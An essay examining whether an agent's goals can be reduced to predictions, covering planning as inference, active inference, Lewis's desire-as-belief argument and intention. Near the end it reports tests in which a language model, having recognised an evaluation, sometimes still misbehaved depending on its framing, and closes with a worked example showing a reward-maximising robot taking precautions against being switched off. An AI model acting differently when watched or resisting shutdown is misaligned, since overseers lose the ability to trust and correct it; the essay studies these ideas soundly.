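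In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon derive both an agent's states and its rewards from its goal. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a set of preferences between experiences. Experiences that are equally good for the goal belong to the same *telic state*, though strictly the definition groups probability distributions over experiences. If someone only wants to reach the park, six different routes from her home count as one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her café form one state and the rest form another. The idea comes partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects together as cups because all of them can be used for drinking.

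This fits the case of the two corridors, where the operator's goal determined what the robot had to remember. The experimental support is weaker. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied an earlier version of the theory to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. They estimated how much weight each rat's goal gave to larger amounts, shorter delays and one side over the other. The rats gave significantly more weight to amount and delay than simulated rats that chose at random. But this goal is a weighted sum of outcomes and choices, which an ordinary reward function could also express, so the result doesn't show whether the goal or the reward came first.

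If goals determine what an agent values, it is also unclear how the agent chooses its goals. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon recognise that an agent can't choose a goal using the values that the goal itself supplies, and that if it used higher preferences instead, those would need still higher ones to justify them. They suggest that agents favour goals whose telic states they can reach with limited changes to their policies. Early in a chess game, for example, a player does better to aim at developing her pieces than at checkmate, which is too distant to guide her next move.

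That is a reasonable way to choose a subgoal, but it can't explain why she wants to win. A second player with exactly the opposite preferences would most want to lose. Games that are equally good for her would be equally good for him, so both players would have the same telic states, and with the same abilities they would find those states equally easy to reach. Ease of control therefore gives neither a reason to prefer winning to losing.

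## Can a goal itself be a prediction?

Some theorists try to explain goals without reward. On their view, a chess player who wants to win predicts, in a special sense of the word, that she will win, and chooses moves that make the prediction come true. If they are right, goals can be reduced to prediction alone.

### Reasoning backwards from success

Vision scientists often describe seeing as reasoning from effects to causes. The brain receives a pattern of light and infers which scene produced it. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, proposed that the brain chooses actions in the same way, by assuming that reward has occurred and inferring which course of action best explains it. This is called *planning as inference*.

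The agent can't simply assume that it received the largest possible reward, because that reward may be out of reach. Solway and Botvinick therefore let the probability of a yes-or-no event stand for the size of a reward. If a rat values the food from one lever at 2 and the food from another at 1, the event has a probability of 1 after the first food and 0.75 after the second. The robot that needs a key to deliver its parcel is a simpler case, since we can treat the delivery itself as success. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action:

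$$p(a\mid \text{success})=\frac{p(a)\,p(\text{success}\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(\text{success}\mid a')}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take action $a$ before it considers success, so it represents habit. Suppose the robot habitually goes straight to the door 90 per cent of the time and fetches the key 10 per cent of the time. Going straight to the door succeeds with probability 0.2, and fetching the key succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability of going straight there and succeeding is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of fetching the key and succeeding is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Given success, the probability that the robot fetched the key is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. A robot that draws its action from these probabilities still goes straight to the door, the worse choice, two times in three, and a robot that takes the most probable action always does.

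The calculation correctly gives what the robot probably did if it succeeded, but the robot needs to know which action would give it the best chance of succeeding. Without the habit, the key's probability rises to 9/11. The robot then chooses correctly if it takes the most probable action, but if it picks an action at random according to these probabilities, it still goes straight to the door 2 times in 11.

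Solway and Botvinick solve this by repeating the inference, each time treating the result as the robot's new habit and assuming success again. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the key by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the key's probability rises from 10 per cent to 33, 69, 91 and then 98 per cent. They proved that this procedure converges on the best policy even if the agent starts with a bias towards a worse one. In effect, the robot infers which route would best explain a long run of successes, and that is the route most likely to succeed each time.

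Repetition also helps when one choice depends on another. Suppose a rat in a maze can turn left towards a junction with 4 pieces of food on one side and none on the other, or right towards a junction with 3 pieces on one side and 2 on the other. If it hasn't yet decided which way to go at the second junction, turning left is worth 2 pieces on average and turning right 2.5, so the first round of inference favours the wrong turn. Later rounds favour the left turn, because by then the rat expects to choose well at the second junction.

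### Assuming good luck

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in general. He introduced a variable for whether each step was "optimal", and set the probability of a step being optimal proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step. If the result of every action is certain, the most probable sequence of actions, given that every step was optimal, is the one with the highest total reward.

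When results are uncertain, the agent can also explain its success by good luck. Suppose the parcel robot can deliver a small parcel for a guaranteed 5 points or try to deliver a large one, which earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The large parcel is worth 1 point on average. But the inference gives the small parcel a weight of $e^5$, about 148, and the large parcel a weight of $0.1e^{10}+0.9e^0$, about 2,204. A robot with no habit of choosing either parcel would try the large one 94 per cent of the time.

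Levine explains that such an agent reasons as though it had some control over chance. His correction is to fix the probabilities of the results at their real values and let the inference change only the policy. In terms of values, this replaces the first of these equations with the second:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

In the first equation, one very good result can outweigh many bad ones. The second takes an ordinary average, as the Bellman equation does. The large parcel is now worth 1 and the small one 5, so the robot tries the large one about 2 per cent of the time. An engineer can eliminate these remaining attempts by dividing the rewards by a number called the *temperature* and lowering that number towards zero. The inference therefore agrees with ordinary maximisation only after the engineer has removed its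 assumption of good luck and lowered the temperature.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that the kinds of inference earlier researchers had used for planning were adequate only where chance plays a small part. They showed that planning is a separate kind of inference, with its own weights on the terms that measure uncertainty. Planning can therefore be a form of inference, but it differs from inferring a cause from its effect, as a detective or a visual system does.

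Researchers met the same problem with *decision transformers*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. These use the type of network behind chatbots to learn from recordings of behaviour. Each step in a recording is labelled with the total reward that followed it. An engineer then gives the trained network a high total, and it produces the action that usually came before such totals. Chen and colleagues reported that the method matched or beat earlier methods of learning from recordings on several standard tasks, including Atari games.

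Suppose a decision transformer learns from 1,000 days of the parcel robot's behaviour. The robot went straight to the door on 900 days and delivered on 180 of them. On the other 100 days it fetched the key, and it delivered on 90. If the engineer asks for a delivery, the network imitates the 270 successful days, and on two thirds of those the robot went straight to the door. In 2022 Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed that decision transformers can fail in this way when results depend on chance. Their solution was to group similar recordings and label each one with its group's average reward, although the method was meant to do without such expected values. Days with the key would then be labelled 0.9 and the others 0.2, so the robot would always fetch the key when asked for 0.9.

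### Preferences as probabilities

Levine's agent still receives a reward, although his equations turn it into a probability. In active inference, the theory on which agents act to make their own preferred predictions come true, the probabilities come first. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes planning as inference as replacing the reward function with a distribution over desired future states. The agent has one distribution for what it forecasts and another for what it prefers, and it scores each plan $\pi$ by its *expected free energy*:

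$$G(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o_\tau\mid\pi)\,\|\,\hat p(o_\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q(s_\tau\mid\pi)}\,H\big[p(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)\big]\Big)$$

The sum runs over future steps $\tau$, and the agent prefers plans with a low $G$. The first term, the *risk*, measures how far the agent's forecast of outcomes under the plan, $q(o_\tau\mid\pi)$, is from its preferred outcomes, $\hat p(o_\tau)$. To calculate it, the agent multiplies each outcome's forecast probability by the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to preferred probability, then adds up the results.

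The second term is the *ambiguity*, how uncertain the agent would still be about what it will observe if it knew the state of the world. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) illustrates its effect with someone who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there. Some versions also subtract a third term, *novelty*, how much the agent expects to learn about the fixed features of its environment, such as where the walls are.

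Suppose the parcel robot's preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to delivery and 0.1 to no delivery. The robot can always see whether it has delivered the parcel, so the ambiguity is zero. Besides its usual two routes, it can now use a back entrance that is always open. To compare this with ordinary decision theory, we can define the utility of an outcome as the natural logarithm of its preferred probability. Delivery then has a utility of −0.11, and no delivery has a utility of −2.30.

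| Route | Chance of delivery | Risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 0.2 | 1.36 | −1.86 |
| Key first | 0.9 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Back entrance | 1 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

An agent that maximises expected utility uses the back entrance. The active inference agent fetches the key, because a 90 per cent chance of delivery matches its preferences exactly, whereas certain delivery exceeds the preferred probability. This would be a strange way to want something. The designer can avoid it by raising the preferred probability of delivery above about 96 per cent, which gives the back entrance the lower risk.

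We can see the general relation by rearranging the formula. For each step,

$$G=-\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln \hat p(o)]-I(o;s)$$

The first part is minus the expected utility. The second, $I(o;s)$, is the information about the state of the world that the agent expects to gain from its observation. So active inference ranks plans exactly as expected utility does when every plan is equally informative, for instance when the outcome of every plan is certain. The two rankings also agree in practice when the preferences are strong enough to outweigh the information. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, calls planning as inference a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory if utilities and log probabilities coincide.

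### What is it worth to find out?

A planner that maximises expected utility also values information, but only if it could lead to a better choice. If the parcel robot doesn't know which of two hooks holds the key, it should look before reaching. An active inference agent also values information it can't use. Suppose there is an even chance that a cat is behind a curtain on the robot's route, and the robot has no preference about what it sees there. Looking would give it 0.69 units of information (the natural logarithm of 2). With the original preference for a 90 per cent chance of delivery, the robot would look even if the detour halved its chance of delivery to 45 per cent. Once it knew whether the cat was there, it would have no further reason to look.

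Perhaps animals and people are curious in this way. But such curiosity doesn't require active inference, because a designer could give a reward-maximising agent a bonus for learning. Levine's framework has no such bonus. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argued that his framing performs badly even on simple problems because it doesn't account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

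In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) tested what the information terms contribute. Expected free energy alone doesn't prevent the inference from assuming good luck, so they first added Levine's kind of correction, in the form that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had derived. They ran 1,000 episodes in each of three small simulated worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes that it can't see clearly, and it can use a step to switch on a better sensor. The complete method succeeded in 95.9 per cent of episodes there, compared with 54.5 per cent for a planner that maximised expected reward.

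In RockSample, the agent can collect three rocks of unknown quality or leave for a fixed reward of 1. It can also check a rock from a distance, but the reading may be wrong. The complete method checked the rocks, retrieved 98.7 per cent of the good ones and received an average reward of 4.01. All the other methods went straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, where the agent must find gold while avoiding a pit and a monster, the complete method succeeded in 40.7 per cent of episodes, the best alternative in 24.0 per cent and the reward planner in 5.5 per cent.

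These differences are large, but the reward planner was a weak baseline because it didn't take into account that a reading would change its later choices. In RockSample, checking the rocks raised the average reward from 1 to about 4, so a planner that did account for this would have checked them for the reward alone. Active inference can also account for how later choices will depend on what the agent learns. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) scores an action by adding its risk and ambiguity to the average score of what the agent would do next, given what it would believe by then. The calculation works backwards from later steps much as the Bellman equation does, with expected free energy in place of reward.

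### New goals for a trained robot

If a goal is a preferred observation, an engineer should be able to give a trained agent a new goal without further reward. Han, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, using a simulated ball-shaped robot with an all-round camera. Over 400,000 steps, the robot learned by reinforcement to leave a T-shaped maze by either of two exits, earning 100 points for getting out and losing 10 for hitting a wall. At the same time, it learned to predict its camera images. Its movements depended on a pair of numbers that Han and colleagues call an intention. When the robot acted from habit, the intention was random, and it left by one exit or the other.

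Han and colleagues then stopped the training and gave the robot goals for which it had never received a reward. It had to reach the place shown in a picture, see as much of a certain colour as possible, or avoid a colour. At each step, the robot searched for intentions that would make its predicted images over the next 16 steps fit the goal, with a penalty for straying far from its habits. The researchers tested 32 trained robots six times on each goal. The robots reached the pictured place in 97.9 per cent of runs. They succeeded in 97.4 and 100 per cent of runs with the two colours they had to seek, and in 99.5 and 100 per cent with the two they had to avoid.

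The colour goals were easier than they sound. A run counted as a success if the robot left by the correct exit, and choosing between two exits at random would succeed half the time. Han and colleagues also point out that the robots' habits already included roughly the routes they needed. To choose among those routes, though, the robots still had to predict what they would see.

Like the planners that work towards a goal image, these robots fit the mechanism claim, but the programmer gave them their new goals. They learned only their skills from reward. *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) had already suggested, based on a similar robot, that flexible planning may need both reward learning and active inference. The robot did not choose its own goal in either study.

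### The dark room

People and animals don't usually look for dark, silent rooms and stay in them for the rest of their lives. This seems to count against the idea that agents act to make their predictions come true. If they did, we might expect them to go wherever prediction is easiest, and nothing surprising ever happens in such a room.

Friston, Thornton and Clark gave the standard reply in 2012. What counts as surprising depends on the creature, and animals have evolved to expect to be fed, to move about and to explore. An animal that stayed in the dark room would grow hungrier, contrary to what its model predicts for an animal of its kind.

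This reply depends on the robot's preferences, as the formula for expected free energy shows. In the dark, the parcel robot sees black whatever is in the room, so the ambiguity is zero, the best possible score, and only the risk can make it leave. If it has no preference among the things it might see, the risk is lowest where it expects the greatest variety, so it will leave. But a robot seeking variety would go to a kaleidoscope as readily as to a customer's door. The formula explains why it goes to the door only if the preference distribution favours deliveries.

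In "What do predictive coders want?" (2018), Colin Klein argued that the dark room is a serious problem for attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone. The woman who finds every café shut still wants coffee, though she no longer expects to get any. If she had only one distribution, learning that the cafés were shut would remove her goal. Gershman makes a similar point about someone born into poverty, who may be very likely to go without basic goods but still doesn't want to. So the theory needs a second distribution that stays the same when the forecast changes. Critics say this second distribution is just desire with a different name.

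The mathematics supports them. Nuijten and colleagues make the preferred probability of a state proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its reward, so taking logarithms of the preferences recovers the rewards up to a constant. The complaint that reward already contains a goal therefore applies equally to the preference distribution. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) even adds a separate term that penalises actions that would put an intended endpoint out of reach. With such a term, the parcel robot would avoid dropping the parcel in the canal because no later action could deliver it.

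Andy Clark, who co-wrote the standard reply, defended the predictive theory in "Beyond Desire?" (2020) against the charge that it leaves no room for desire. In his view, desires are predictions with a special role in guiding action. This position is reasonable, but it makes the theory an account of how desires work and gives up on explaining behaviour without them. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued in the same year that a theory that relies on expectations alone leaves important parts of behaviour unexplained.

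Steven Byrnes objects to the word "prediction" in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). One can say that an old-fashioned thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make this true. A weather computer predicts in the ordinary sense, by producing a signal now that approximates one that will arrive later. Byrnes thinks that using one word for both hides the special ability of brains to build and consult detailed models. He adds that an engineer who thinks about feedback can easily work out what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on. Byrnes doubts that describing the thermostat as a predictor would help.

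Byrnes mainly criticises the *free energy principle*, the broader doctrine behind active inference. He says the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact. A commenter replied that active inference is a separate theory of how agents choose, and could be false. But another of Byrnes's arguments also applies to active inference. When the woman finds the café door locked, she learns what she should have predicted, but not which other action would have got her coffee. To learn that, she has to try other actions and see how well they turn out. Reinforcement learning was designed to solve this problem, which remains even if her goal is written as a prediction.

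## Is wanting something different from expecting it?

If active inference needs a separate distribution for preferences, as its critics say, it has not reduced wanting to expecting. Many philosophers think every attempt at this reduction will fail, because wanting and expecting have different functions. Others argue that intentions, which also move people to act, are beliefs about what one is going to do.

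### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Michael Thompson explains in his entry on Anscombe in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) that if both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*. Beliefs are meant to match the world, and desires are meant to have the world match them.

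Someone who says "I'm going to fail this exam" may be stating an expectation or an intention. Anscombe distinguished the two by the justification the speaker would give. "I haven't done any work" is evidence that he will fail, while "I want to annoy my parents" explains why he wants to fail. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses a trickier answer, "Because I always do what I want", which is evidence that he will fail only if he already intends to.

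The phrase "meant to" is awkward for a reduction because it seems to refer to a purpose. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith restated the difference between belief and desire in terms of what each tends to do. When someone sees that her cup is empty, her belief that there is coffee in it tends to disappear, while her desire for coffee in it tends to persist and make her fill it. These are only tendencies, since people cling to some beliefs against the evidence and stop wanting some things they can't have, but an engineer can look for them in a machine.

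By this test, the planning robot's world model consists of beliefs. The 10 points for a delivery work like a desire, because a failed delivery doesn't reduce them. The model-free robot's stored values behave both ways. Its value of 8.1 for fetching the key falls when the expected reward stops coming, as a belief would, and it also sends the robot to the hook, as a desire would. So a value in reinforcement learning is partly a prediction, and it works as a desire only because the robot picks the action with the highest value. If the robot picked the lowest instead, it could start with the same predictions and leave the key on its hook.

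### Could a belief about what is good be enough?

Philosophers trace to David Hume the view that belief alone moves no one to act. The woman's belief that the canal path leads to the café moves her to take it only if she wants something there. Lewis (1988) defended this view in *Desire as Belief*. On this view, people are disposed to do what they believe will serve their desires, and without any desires they would never be moved to do one thing rather than another.

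An opponent could argue that a man who believes it would be good to help an old lady across the road needs no further desire to help her. If beliefs about what is good were enough to make an agent act, its world model could include facts about goodness along with facts about doors and keys, and an agent that knew enough would have goals without any separate source of value.

Lewis turned one version of this idea into an equation and argued that it contradicts the standard theory of rational belief. Let $V(A)$ be how much an agent desires that $A$ is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $G$ be the claim that $A$ is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for any rational agent,

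$$V(A)=P(G)$$

The simplest form of his argument, from a second paper in 1996, has five steps:

1. Suppose the thesis is true, and stays true whatever the agent learns.
2. Learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is.
3. Once the agent has learned $A$, her probability for $G$ is $P(G\mid A)$, so by the thesis that is now the value of $A$.
4. By the second step, this equals the old value, $P(G)$. So $P(G\mid A)=P(G)$, which means that $A$ and $G$ are independent.
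5. A rational agent can learn something that destroys this independence, so the thesis is false.

Suppose a new café may open on the woman's street. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it will open and 0.5 to the claim that its opening would be good, and she treats the two as independent. A neighbour she trusts then tells her that either the café will open or its opening would be good.

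| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It opens, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It opens, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It doesn't open, but that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It doesn't open, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the café would be good has risen to 2/3, but the probability that it would be good given that it opens is still 1/2. According to the thesis, she should desire the café to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 as soon as she hears that it is opening, which contradicts the second step.

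The gap would be larger if the neighbour ruled out the first row instead, because the probability of goodness would then be 1/3 overall and zero if the café opens. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the gap can be large in either direction, so requiring only that desire and belief be nearly equal or proportional doesn't help. An agent who kept to the thesis could not revise her beliefs in the standard way.

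### What the replies give up

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) reduces the problem to three claims that can't all be true: (1) the desire for something always matches the belief that it is desirable, (2) learning that something is true never changes the desire for it, and (3) whether something is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable. Followers of Hume reject the first claim, and anyone who defends it has to reject one of the other two.

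*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects the claim that learning leaves desire unchanged. In the decision theory that Lewis used, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, and nobody welcomes news she already has. Suppose having the café is always 2 units better than not having it, and 0 is neutral. At a probability of 0.5, news that it will open is worth 1. At 0.9, the news is worth 0.2, and once she is certain, it is worth nothing. A drawback of this reply is that "desire" no longer covers a person's attachment to what she already has. The reply also doesn't save the simple thesis, because the paper refutes every version that allows only two levels of goodness.

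Bradley and List show that a defender can instead reject the correlations by separating facts from values. The thesis faces no problem if the agent's beliefs about what will happen are independent of her beliefs about what is desirable, and she learns only facts. This defence excludes messages like the neighbour's, which mix facts and values, and people whose beliefs about the two are connected. It also restricts the thesis to factual claims. Bradley and List don't think the separation is always possible. When it isn't, they see no reason to expect desires to stay the same as a person learns.

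Hájek and Pettit allow the meaning of "good" to depend on the agent's state of mind. When her beliefs change, the claim whose probability matches her desire can then change too, and the equation may survive. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since one can find a claim with a matching probability for almost any desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories make goodness relative in this way. Their reply means giving up the idea that one fixed fact about goodness underlies everyone's desire for the same thing.

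Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the probability that something is good with its expected goodness. If the café is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, the woman should desire it to degree 6. Broome thinks Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's version is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends Broome's version by letting the content of claims about value vary. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

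This dispute is about logic, so experiments on brains can't settle it. It concerns the belief that something would be *good*, not the expectation that it will *happen*. Even if Lewis was wrong, anyone who wants to put goodness into the world model has to say what would correct a mistaken belief about it. Finding the café locked wouldn't correct the woman's belief that coffee is good. If only disappointing coffee could, the correction is a reward prediction error, and her belief is a value in the reinforcement learning sense.

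### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

The exam candidate who intends to fail presumably also expects to. According to the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Intention*, philosophers widely hold that an intention requires both motivation and some kind of belief. *Cognitivists* hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Some cognitivists identify the intention with that belief, and Clark names David Velleman and Kieran Setiya among them in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*.

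In Velleman's version, the woman at the roadworks decides to take the canal route by coming to expect that she will. Like other people, she wants to understand what she is doing, so she tends to do what she expects to do, and the expectation comes true. Setiya thinks the belief itself can motivate her, which makes it partly like a desire. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that intending to do something is simply believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

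These beliefs have unusual grounds. The woman's reason for believing that she will take the canal path is that it is a good way to get coffee. That would be a bad reason for believing that the café is open. A cognitivist can reply that believing she will go by the canal helps to make her go, whereas believing the café is open does nothing to open it.

However, if she believed that she would stay at home, that would come true too. Evidence can't decide between two beliefs when adopting either would make it true, so something else has to, and the obvious candidate is her desire for coffee. Velleman's account also relies on a desire, the desire to understand oneself. So even if intentions are beliefs, it doesn't follow that wants are.

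Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doubts that it is working, but if all ten come out, he has made them intentionally. So he apparently intended something he did not believe he would do. A cognitivist might say that he intended only to press hard, but he will think he has failed if the tenth sheet is blank, however hard he pressed.

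A weaker form of cognitivism requires only that deciding to make legible carbon copies raises the man's confidence that he will succeed. Suppose it rises from almost nothing to 30 per cent. He is then 70 per cent confident that at least one copy will be illegible, and we can't tell from these figures which result he is trying to produce. Clark thinks that intending to do something does entail believing that one will do it, although the belief is no part of the intention. That leaves room for a separate motivating state, but Clark still has to explain why the man seems to intend to make every copy legible without believing that he will.

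A belief can also make itself true without being an intention. A nervous speaker who is convinced that she will stammer may stammer because of that belief. If intention were defined by self-fulfilment alone, her belief would count as an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler can exclude it because she did not reach it by weighing up reasons to stammer.

### Two mechanisms or one?

In a 2025 forum discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, said that he sometimes gets out of bed by picturing himself doing so and letting the picture turn into movement. Readers asked whether active inference had inspired the technique. He said the technique was older than the theory, which he rejects, and that prediction and planning are very different kinds of cognitive work. But he conceded that human brains, which he considers badly designed, reuse some of their predictive machinery to send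 control signals. He was therefore making one claim about good design and another about how brains work.

In the 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan put a similar objection to Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs. Suppose someone's brain predicts that she will see her hand holding a cup, and a photograph of exactly that is beside her. She could reduce the prediction error by looking at the photograph. But if the prediction is supposed to explain how she picks up the cup, her hand has to move. So prediction errors seem to affect eyes and hands differently.

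Kulveit agreed that wanting differs from expecting, but he located the difference at the periphery of the body. He imagined muscles that can only signal how contracted they are, so the brain predicts their signals just as it predicts signals from the eyes. If a muscle contracted to 0.6 receives a prediction of 0.75 and can now contract slightly to reduce the error, it begins to act, even though nothing deeper in the brain has to change.

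This may explain how a predicted movement becomes a real one. Kulveit appeals to "fixed priors" to explain why the brain predicts that movement. These are expectations about things like body temperature that evolution set and that evidence doesn't revise, so a person who is cold doesn't learn to expect to be cold. By Smith's test, such an expectation is closer to a desire than to a belief.

Kulveit expects people to confuse what they hope for with what they expect if brains use the same machinery for both. Someone longing to see a friend may mistake strangers for the friend. People do make such mistakes, but separate systems that influence each other could produce them too. Robinson and Berridge's rats are better evidence for some separation, because they began to approach the salt lever without having learned anything new about what it signalled. Kulveit could reply that the rats' expectation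 of a normal salt level had been fixed all along, but it would still be a different kind of expectation from the one they had learned about the lever.

### Predicting one's own choices

Another participant in the 2025 discussion accepted Yudkowsky's distinction for an agent with few possible actions, but not for someone deciding what essay to write. Nobody can compare every possible essay, so the writer has to decide about the parts. Whether to write for Alice or for Bob depends on whether the essay will include a certain idea. So while choosing the reader, the writer predicts whether the idea will be included, even though the writer also decides this when choosing the ideas.

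Someone else added that the two can depend on each other. A programmer starting a project should redesign its foundations first only if she is going to build the ambitious version rather than the modest one. But which version she builds depends partly on what she learns from the early work, so she has to predict her own decision to decide where to start.

The Bellman equation contains the same dependence. The value it gives to holding the key is based on the assumption that the robot will choose the best action afterwards, which amounts to a forecast of the robot's own choice. In a small problem, the robot can work backwards from the end and make each forecast correct, but an agent that can't finish the calculation has to guess what it will do.

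Predicting and deciding can still lead to different answers about the same action. In an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, someone has to decide whether to accept an invitation to review a book. The best result would be for him to accept and write the review, and the worst would be for him to accept and never write it. He knows that if he accepts, he probably won't write it. He should accept if he treats writing the review as part of his plan, but decline if he treats it as something to predict. Philosophers disagree about which he should do, and an engineer building an agent would have to choose one answer. The example shows that a planner needs to predict its own choices, but not that predicting a choice is the same as making it.

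### Goals in the form of models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that an agent's goal is the same sort of thing as its world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He contrasts this with a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a score. An architect with an ideal cathedral in mind may not know how to score every other cathedral, or whether to prefer a 60 per cent chance of one to a 40 per cent chance of another. But she can see how the parts should fit together and keep moving the design towards the ideal.

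Ngo thinks we can speak of the distance between what an agent believes and what it wants. The planners that compare a camera image with a goal image already work this way. They also show the idea's limits, because Liu and colleagues proved that an agent that only reduces the distance can get stuck where it needs a detour. Ngo recognises that steering towards a goal works best close to it. For example, a company's chief executive can keep correcting its course, but a schoolgirl who wants to run a company has to compare whole plans for getting there.

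A commenter suggested that goal-models might also help an agent cope with discovering that something central to its values doesn't exist. An alchemist who had only a list of scores that rewarded having the philosopher's stone would have nothing to guide him once he learned that it didn't exist. A model of why the stone mattered and how it fitted in with his other aims might let him find a substitute.

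Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know exactly what a world model is. If he is right, beliefs and goals could have the same format, as the shopper's list and the detective's do, but the agent would still have to use them differently. Ngo suggests that people choose their goals to fit how they see themselves, for example as successful or good. A reader asked where these identities come from. The reply, which amounts to the origin claim, was that they have to fit earlier identities, and that the earliest ones depend on what the brain's chemistry rewarded.

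### Language models that predict themselves

A researcher whom Ngo mentored applied similar ideas to language models in 2026. In this proposal, a language model that acts in the world has no utility function and only makes predictions, some of them about itself. Its *actions* are beliefs that become more likely to be true because the model holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". "I will be hydrated" may also fit that description, so the definition limits actions to a smallest set of such beliefs about the model itself. A *goal* is something that the model predicts will happen and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the model's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the model doesn't expect it.

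The proposal draws on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by researchers at Google DeepMind. In about a quarter of the cases in which the model recognised an evaluation, it behaved unethically anyway. It tended to misbehave if it judged the situation to be a puzzle or a simulation, but not if it judged it to be a trap. According to the proposal, this suggests that the model continues whatever story seems most coherent and has no stable preference. But a model with a stable preference for doing what the testers expected might behave in the same way, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

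The proposal's author admits that the definition leaves out long-term goals the agent thinks it is unlikely to achieve. A young athlete who trains for an Olympic medal doesn't expect to win one, so by this definition winning isn't her goal. Davidson's man with the carbon paper raises the same problem. The suggested solution is a strong bias towards the belief "I will win a medal", which forces her beliefs about diet and exercise to adjust to it. But a belief that resists evidence and changes her behaviour to fit it has the direction of fit of a desire. The nervous speaker is also a problem for the definition. She predicts her stammer and the prediction helps to cause it, so the definition seems to count her stammering as an action.

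Kulveit's interview explains how a predictor could come to act. When a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, its predictions don't change the text. He compares this to watching hundreds of security cameras without knowing where in the building you are. The quickest way to find yourself is to wave and see which screen shows it. A model in use can do something similar, because its output becomes part of its later input. Some of the output also ends up on the internet, where later models train on it. Kulveit expects that the tighter this loop becomes, the more a predictor will behave like an agent and change the world to match its predictions.

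The loop alone doesn't determine which predictions the agent will try to make true. Kulveit thinks a language model could get something like fixed priors from later training, which teaches it what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these priors are very firmly fixed, since people could undo the safety training of very large models for less than a hundred dollars.

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks in which each output affects what the model reads next. The updates depend on how well the task went, not on how accurately the model predicted the text. If a model acquires a goal this way, the goal comes from reward, even though the model still acts by predicting the next word.

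## Does self-preservation follow from predicting consequences?

The calculation that makes the parcel robot fetch a key can also make it protect itself. Suppose that on 30 per cent of the days when it fetches the key, someone then switches it off until the next morning. A robot that is off delivers nothing, so the value of fetching the key drops from 8.1 to 0.7 × 8.1 = 5.67. The robot could instead take a precaution that removes the risk but adds one step. The extra step multiplies the value by the discount of 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. This is more than 5.67, so the robot takes the precaution, although it has no fear of being switched off and gets no reward for staying on.

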